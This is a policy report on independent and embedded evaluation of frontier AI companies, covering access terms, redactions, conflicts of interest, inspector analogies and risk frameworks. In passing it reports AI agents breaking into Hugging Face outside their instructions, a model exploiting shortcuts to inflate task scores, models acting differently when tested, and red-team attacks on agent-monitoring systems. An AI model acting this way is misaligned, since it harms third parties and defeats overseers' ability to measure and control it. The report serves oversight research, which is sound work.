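OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report whether they are measuring an ability, testing safeguards or comparing models. They should also describe the exact system, their budget, and the harness, which is the software and tools that let the model carry out the task. These details can change the result. In one hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was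 still rising at the larger budget, so the best score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

The playbook also covers checks for misleading scores. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded cases in which the model had exploited shortcuts to get credit. A reader who saw only one of these figures would get a poor idea of the model's abilities.

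This is good advice about measurement, but OpenAI's list of what reports should include leaves out conflicts of interest, any access the developer refused, and the developer's power over the text. Its recommendations are also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and under the contract excerpts OpenAI has a large say in what is confidential.

The AAIMES Network is an international network of government testers. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and report statistical uncertainty. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

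The Canadian advice is to be open by default, but to give different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. For example, if an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs the exact method to fix the problem, while the public needs to know that the safeguards failed and roughly how much skill the attack took.

Evaluators should also be free to say what a developer wouldn't show them. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what they excluded and why, including any access the developer refused. They think the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors can. For example, if a developer withheld its list of internal models, the auditor would report that it couldn't confirm the developer's claim to have tested them all. The auditor shouldn't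 assume from the refusal that a model is dangerous.

Under terms like OpenAI's, an evaluator might need the developer's permission even to report that the developer refused a request. The contract should therefore guarantee the right to report refusals, and it should do so before testing starts. A statement like "We asked for a list of internal models and the company declined" reveals no trade secrets, so a developer would struggle to justify deleting it.

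## Can evaluators who work inside an AI company stay independent?

Embedded evaluators can avoid many of the limits on outside testers, who may have only a week with a nearly finished model and see only the documents the developer sends them. An evaluator inside the company can watch a model during training, question the people who build it and notice gaps in the records. But embedded evaluators also spend every day with the people they review, and can stay only as long as the company allows.

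AI companies began admitting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, so there are still few results to judge the idea by.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the AI industry to slow down. Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to check that the others were doing so, so Amodei proposed that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. He committed Anthropic to do this even if no one else did. In the passage that SE Gyges quotes, these evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, meaning whether models, both finished and in training, pursue the aims their developer intended.

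Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reports that he described the access as "employee level".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. Anthropic, which signed it, summarises the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that wording, a company could comply by hiring a firm that works entirely off-site.

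This followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argued that some of the most severe risks appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. It added that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. These are strong arguments for inside access, although Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made them.

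### Anthropic's arrangement

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The six employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

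METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it also decides what belongs in each category. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

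Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's part of the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

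Accenture could therefore do much to relieve the shortage of evaluators. But it is now investing alongside the company it will evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business might exclude it, depending on how much of its work involves frontier companies' products. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

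### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Unlike Anthropic's open-ended arrangement with METR, the Transluce and Apollo projects have a fixed length and defined subjects.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Six people, for four months |
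| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring systems |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact set categories | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results about internal-only models | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
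| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | What access OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment, while OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR takes no payment from developers either.

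The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the benefit that embedding evaluators could have for the public. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, and Apollo expects some of the worst risks to appear first in internal models. If Transluce finds that the model deceives its users, the public report can't include that result. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee is a useful safeguard if it is willing to overrule the company's executives, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it does.

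Apollo's project investigates whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them. It covers training, testing and internal use, and also examines whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo has a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

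One of Apollo's conditions is that it can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for two days in August. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it. If the only evidence is the engineer's word, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to it, and can report a refusal. This protects OpenAI against rumour and misunderstanding, but it also means that an employee's warning reaches the public only if there is a record of the problem or the company admits it.

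METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Within the agreed access, METR will be able to set its own priorities, test versions of the model saved during the run, and examine the monitoring records. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

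Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz is right that this looks like contract work. By the ISO/IEC definitions it may well be first-party testing, which can be valuable without being independent. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

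### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

So far, evaluators working inside AI companies have not had the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and it had little reason to understate terms it had just negotiated. The access also ends after six weeks, while an employee's job usually lasts longer. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

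OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but he points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise and worries that it may be retreating from it. OpenAI's best defence is that the programme is only a start. The title of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* implies more to come, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

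A limited first phase makes sense when neither side has done this before. Companies have to protect unreleased models, and evaluators can be targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believes they got no sensitive information. But security doesn't explain every restriction. OpenAI could give a small, vetted team broad, long-term access, as Anthropic has done, at least formally.

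The agreements contain some terms that Anthropic could copy. Transluce will publish a record of what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's agreement rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important product of inside access so far. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than its safety work. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with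 research.

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

That table shows readers where the argument has gaps but doesn't supply the missing evidence. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Outside experts would want to check METR's reasoning in this situation, but readers have to rely on the judgement of a few people who have seen the evidence.

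Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could make the problem worse. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any detail about how a company uses AI to do research. METR also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment, whereas three weeks earlier Anthropic had described only narrow categories.

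An evaluator can see a great deal inside an AI company and still leave the public with little to examine. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes this problem well. Even with good access, evaluators may not get good evidence themselves, because they could choose the wrong test. For example, an evaluator who tests a model alone may misjudge an agent that combines the model with other software. At a TechCrunch event in October, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

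### The August risk report

METR's second publication on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows more clearly what inside access can add. It reviews the section on the danger from AI speeding up research in a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data for the review.

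The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

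The public statement was technically consistent with the estimate, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, a difference far too small to matter when the estimate is so uncertain. A reader of the public report would probably have assumed a larger margin. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

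Finding this discrepancy took someone who could compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately, and who was allowed to publish the comparison. Testing the released models could not have revealed it. The discovery was still fairly modest, because Amodei had already named AI-accelerated research as his first concern in September. Anthropic also chose to show METR the private report, and a company that hides its records is much harder to catch than an honest one that phrases things too favourably.

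On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic's stated reason doesn't establish whether it did.

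METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the same section of an earlier risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR later published an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. Anthropic still invited METR in five months later and gave it more access than before. This is some evidence against the fear that any criticism will end an evaluator's relationship with a company, although METR's criticism has so far been about reasoning and wording, and it has not had to say that Anthropic should withdraw a model.

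### METR's work at OpenAI

METR has also produced useful results from short stays. In March, it described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company's own staff have missed without being based there permanently.

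METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a different mandate, which was to examine how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the incident. In late July, METR had set out what questions such an investigation should answer, what access it might require and how investigators should share the findings. METR published its account in August and calls it a "brief independent investigation". METR must have relied on OpenAI's records, since outsiders can't otherwise read the reasoning of its internal agents. An investigation after an incident can explain what went wrong, but it starts with the records the company kept. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI might have seen the same behaviour in time to warn someone.

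### The case against METR

SE Gyges argued in a September essay that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay makes several objections, some stronger than others.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. A METR employee who writes a harsh report may have to face the people it criticises at lunch or at a party. This is a familiarity threat, and embedding evaluators in a company makes it worse. Under METR's own reasonable-outsider test, a close friend or former partner of someone under review should usually count as having a conflict, and METR could assign someone else. The shared building is harder to deal with case by case because it affects everyone, but METR could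 move to another one.

SE Gyges connects METR, through its funding, to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off. It also funds a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from that programme. The main funders of Coefficient have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

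SE Gyges suspects that everyone understood the RAND money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. If the grant was part of the $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August, it made up about 14% of that. Losing it would hurt METR but probably wouldn't force it to close. METR's free use of Anthropic's models, which SE Gyges values in the millions of dollars, may matter more because Anthropic controls it directly.

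METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. SE Gyges concludes that METR couldn't record what Anthropic is doing. This is correct if the aim is to watch everything, but inspectors in other industries don't do that either. An American nuclear plant with 700 workers might have two resident inspectors, or one for every 350 workers. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, six people from METR would be one for every 500. More importantly, nuclear inspectors can call on specialists from a large government agency, and a nuclear plant changes more slowly than an AI model.

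SE Gyges's best objection, which the essay ranks last, is that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR's staff know that the company could remove them. Publication rights help, because METR could tell the public that Anthropic had removed it, which would embarrass a company that had promised to admit evaluators. But the threat of embarrassment would deter a company only while people were paying attention. A company could also quietly let the arrangement lapse, or gradually stop inviting evaluators to important meetings.

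SE Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" and METR complicit in it. Amodei exaggerated the similarity when he wrote that embedding "has precedent" in banking, but he didn't claim that METR has a regulator's powers. METR had also said that it never meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. A more reasonable complaint is that the public may hear "embedded evaluator" and imagine an inspector who can stop something.

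Bak-Coleman makes a broader case about people who move among companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later worked for a charity that funds AI safety, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Hedley's earlier job is a direct tie to a developer, and readers of any Guidelight report on OpenAI should know about it. Dattani's roles connect two evaluators, METR and Transluce, which makes them less separate than they look, though it gives neither a reason to favour OpenAI. If both approve of OpenAI's safeguards, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two groups with different backers, staff and assumptions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".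 In a field this small, companies could better meet that condition by adding evaluators from other backgrounds, such as security firms or university departments with no ties to AI charities.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to resident inspectors at nuclear plants, while Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners. These inspectors and examiners are government officials, and comparing AI evaluators with them shows what the evaluators lack.

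The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require a plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. "Employee-like access" is therefore an old idea, but at a nuclear plant it is a legal duty. American bank supervisors can also examine any part of a bank's business. Their agencies can issue binding orders, impose fines and remove executives, although only prosecutors can bring the criminal cases that SE Gyges mentions.

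| | Nuclear inspectors | Supervisors at large banks | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Law | Law | Anthropic's agreement |
| Employer | The NRC | Government agencies or Federal Reserve banks | METR |
| Source of money | Mostly fees that plants must pay | Largely fees on banks, or the Federal Reserve's own income | Donations, plus free model use from developers |
| Power to stop dangerous activity | The NRC can order a shutdown | Agencies can issue binding orders | None |
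| Time in one post | Normally up to seven years | Usually about five years for lead examiners | No limit announced |

In both industries, the companies under inspection provide much of the money. They can't refuse to pay or choose a more agreeable inspector, although American banks have sometimes changed their legal form to get a different regulator. This supports the conclusion from the pollution audits in Gujarat that control over the money matters more than its source.

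Rotation would be difficult for AI evaluators. Suppose METR kept six people at each of five developers, and required everyone to spend a year elsewhere after two years inside. It would need 45 people to fill these 30 posts, which is more than its whole staff. Rotation would probably be impractical until the field is larger, unless evaluators could move from one developer to another. Developers might resist such moves, because each evaluator would arrive knowing a competitor's secrets.

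Government inspectors also get too close to the companies they watch. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. The people he interviewed described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. A 2004 US law, passed after the lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there, makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they have supervised.

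The statistical evidence is less clear about whether the hope of a future job causes leniency. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two groups rate the same bank. The economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in a 2014 paper that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap was related to the greater weight state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their having fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

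This study compares one kind of government supervisor with another, so it can't show how a non-profit would behave inside an AI company. It suggests that Bak-Coleman's revolving door may be less important than an evaluator's mission and resources. An evaluator who believes the world needs Anthropic to stay ahead of less careful competitors might be lenient without wanting a job there, and disclosure rules about shares and employment wouldn't reveal that belief.

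Being present also doesn't guarantee that an inspector will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage grew, and they missed it despite having the legal access that AI evaluators want.

SE Gyges argues that societies usually let industries regulate themselves only in areas such as films and video games. Nuclear power is a partial exception. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect plants and keeps its detailed findings confidential. But it works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can still act if an operator ignores the institute's advice. METR and the other embedded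 evaluators have no regulator that can step in if an AI company ignores theirs.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right for evaluators to remain after an unfavourable report would stop a company from expelling its critics. But it wouldn't address METR's close ties to Anthropic, which SE Gyges calls the most serious objection.

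## How do risk management frameworks put independent review into practice?

Evaluators can report a problem, but someone inside the company has to decide what to do about it. Risk management frameworks set out who checks whose work, who receives the results and who makes that decision. Most rely on company employees as reviewers and are designed to keep them separate from the people who built the system.

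### NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes for organisations to aim for, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. MEASURE 1.3, the outcome that deals most directly with independent review, calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not "front-line developers" of the system, or both.

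A company can achieve the outcome in MEASURE 1.3 with its own staff alone. Because the term "front-line" is loose, a manager who gets a bonus when a model launches could take part as an internal expert if they never worked on the model directly. MEASURE 1.3 therefore guards against people reviewing their own work but does little about reviewers' financial interest in the result.

The same outcome calls for consulting users, outside specialists and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates more risk can therefore consult fewer people. That is reasonable when the company bears the risk itself, but not when the risk falls mainly on others, as it does with a model that could help someone make a weapon.

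The Playbook that accompanies NIST's framework gives more demanding advice. Its *Measure* chapter suggests using separate testing teams that can make independent decisions about correcting a system. Organisations should also examine whether their testing process gives people an incentive to find risks. They should assess the "independence and stature" of testers and overseers, and whether they have enough resources.

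NIST doesn't specify how to assess any of this, but a company could check whether testers' bonuses depend on launch dates, whether the head of testing reports to the head of product, and how often a test result delayed a release in the past year. The last check is a good measure of stature, because a company can easily set up an independent team and then ignore it.

NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. According to a notice in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes concerns independent review, though NIST could reword MEASURE 1.3.

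The Playbook's advice on independence cites guidance for American banks and an engineering standard. Both are more specific than NIST about what a reviewer needs.

### Effective challenge in banking

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to make changes.

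Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they work separately from the developers and when their pay and the company's culture support criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to find mistakes. Even highly skilled reviewers also need enough influence that someone has to answer their reports. That influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

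People who use a model can also challenge it, but they have their own biases. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warn in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to SR 11-7, that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The same would apply at an AI company, where a sales team would soon complain about a safety test that wrongly marked a model as dangerous but would have little reason to look for faults in a test that wrongly marked it as safe.

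Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model generally weren't responsible for developing or using it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviewed their work critically and did further checks. Internal auditors then assessed whether the whole system was effective, which meant checking the reviewers more than the models. A large bank could therefore have three layers of internal review.

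The Playbook cites SR 11-7, which American bank regulators replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, and expertise and influence remain part of it, but "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" replaces incentives. The description of effective challenge no longer mentions pay or corporate culture.

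The new guidance also states that the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly true, since a separate team of weak analysts won't find much. But outsiders can check an organisation chart far more easily than rigour. If a company wants outsiders to trust its internal reviewers, showing that they don't report to the people whose work they review still helps.

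SR 26-2 is less strict on banks in other ways. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, but must take more care over the model's limits. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of these systems. The OCC calls them "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. One of the framework's sixteen components covers internal audit and independent challenge. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework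 creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks.

The OCC's most useful idea is to match the independence of review to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. It notes that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By this reasoning, an AI developer should get its most independent review for models that can act on their own or help people cause serious harm, even if they aren't its largest models.

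### Independence in engineering

The Playbook's other source is IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Verification checks whether a product meets the requirements its designers set, while validation checks whether it solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. For a chatbot, verification might confirm that the model refuses every request on a list of dangerous ones, and validation would check whether the list includes the requests that matter.

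IEEE 1012 divides a reviewer's independence into three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help to develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools. This helps them notice mistakes that the developers have stopped seeing.
- Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation from the developers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and can send their findings to senior managers without pressure from the developers.
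- Financial independence means that someone outside the development team controls the reviewers' budget, so the developers can't stop an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

Accountants use "financial independence" more broadly, to include the reviewer's shares and income. A company's own safety team could be financially independent in IEEE's sense if the board set its budget, even if everyone on the team owned company shares.

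The standard also recognises weaker arrangements, such as "embedded" verification, in which staff from the developer's own organisation work alongside the development team. AI companies now use "embedded evaluator" to mean almost the opposite. IEEE (2012) put its definition of independence in an annex marked "informative", so the definition is an explanation and not a requirement. The current edition, IEEE (2025), replaced the 2016 edition that the Playbook cites.

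NASA has a permanent programme that independently reviews its software. The agency's handbook divides independence into technical, managerial and cost independence. NASA writes there that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were discovered well after both began operating, even though its best engineers had worked on them. This supports using reviewers with new methods and perspectives, but the programme is arguing for its own value, and the example doesn't show how many problems independent reviewers catch.

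NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) shows how independent reviewers can influence a project. Reviewers consider whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond to adverse conditions. They log every problem they find and track it until someone closes it. Colleagues check the most serious findings before the project team receives them. At major project reviews, the reviewers judge whether the project has met the criteria for moving on and recommend what to do next, but the project's managers decide.

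AI developers could copy this way of tracking problems with little effort. A company would number each finding from an evaluator, make someone responsible for it and record how it was resolved. The company's next safety report could list the findings still open. Without such a list, a reader may learn that an evaluator found a weakness in a model's safeguards but not whether anyone fixed it.

### What an ISO certificate shows

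An AI company can also hire an outside body to certify its procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes that an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires regular internal audits, for which the organisation must choose objective and impartial auditors. Certification is optional. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

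ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including knowledge of AI. It builds on general rules for certifying management systems. Under those rules, a certification body can't sell consulting on management systems, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it has to wait two years before certifying that client. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate can't be the ones who did the audit.

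These limits are stricter than AEF-1's requirement to disclose conflicts, and the separation of auditing from deciding is worth copying. But the client still selects and pays the certification body.

A certificate shows that an auditor found procedures that met the standard, but not that a particular model is safe or even that the company's tests were difficult enough. One company might refuse to release any model that completes 10% of a set of weapons-related tasks, while another sets its limit at 90%. Both could obtain a certificate if they had assessed the risk, documented the limit and followed their own rules. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products or activities, so readers should check its scope.

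These certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. That suits procedures that change slowly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. For example, a finding about a chatbot's safeguards might lapse when the developer lets the chatbot run code.

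### What AI developers promise

The largest AI developers have written their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. They revise these documents often, so the comparison below gives the version and date of each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
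| Internal challenge | Internal teams review the company's risk assessments | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | Internal governance bodies review the argument that a model is safe enough |
| Trigger for outside review | Certain circumstances in which a risk report must have an outside reviewer | OpenAI judges that a release warrants it, and suitable testers are available | Largely the company's judgement |
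| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | An internal governance body |
| What the company publishes | Regular risk reports, with redactions, and outside reviews of them where required | Selected test results and safeguards | Summaries of test results |
| If reviewers disagree | An outside reviewer can criticise the report publicly, but Anthropic decides | Leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the board can reverse leadership's decision | No detailed public procedure |

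None of these frameworks lets an outside reviewer stop a release. Anthropic's goes furthest in letting outsiders disagree publicly, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI's has the clearest route for overruling the chief executive, because its board can reverse a decision. But the board would first have to learn that the advisory group's objection was serious, and it relies largely on the company's own staff for information.

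The wording of a trigger affects whether outsiders can tell if a company kept its promise. They can check a promise to get outside testing before releasing any model that reaches a published score, but nobody can show that a company broke a promise to get testing whenever it thinks a release warrants it. Developers may reasonably want flexibility when suitable testers are scarce, and they could keep it by committing to explain publicly each time they release a major model without outside review. The EU's code of practice settles some of these choices for developers.

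The companies' internal reviewers best meet the standard of SR 11-7 on competence. Their incentives are weaker, since staff at AI companies commonly hold shares whose value may depend on successful releases. Their influence is hard to judge from outside, because a framework can give a safety group the right to make recommendations without showing how often leaders accept one that would cost the company money.

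### From a test score to a release

A test result can lose its independence between testing and a decision, as in this invented example. A developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of 200 tasks related to planning biological experiments. The testing team runs the tasks on a new model, which clearly completes 82 and clearly fails 88. The other 30 answers are ambiguous.

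1. **Planning the test.** The product team has already announced a launch date, so the testers get four days. They have no time to try better prompts or give the model more attempts, either of which might raise its score. The testers have lost some managerial independence before the test begins.
2. **Grading.** An engineer who helped to train the model grades the 30 ambiguous answers and passes ten of them. The score is 92 out of 200, or 46%. A colleague with no connection to the model might have passed 20, which would have made the score 51% and triggered the safeguards. Here the test loses technical independence.
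3. **Writing the report.** The 95% confidence interval for a score of 46% runs from about 39% to 53%. The head of testing, who reports to the head of product, leaves out the interval and writes that the model is "below the threshold".
4. **Internal challenge.** A well-qualified reviewer from another team receives the report the evening before the release meeting. The reviewer asks for someone else to regrade the ambiguous answers. The head of testing agrees to arrange it after the launch. This reviewer is competent and independent but has no influence over the schedule.
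5. **The recommendation.** A safety committee approves the release by four votes to two. Its summary for the chief executive doesn't mention the two dissenters or their request to wait for the regrading.
6. **The decision.** The chief executive reads that the model is below the threshold and that the committee approved it. Releasing the model seems reasonable on that information.
7. **Publication.** The public report gives the 46% score but not the number of ambiguous answers. An outside evaluator who noticed the problem might need the developer's permission to describe it.
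8. **Follow-up.** Nobody is responsible for the regrading, so it never happens.

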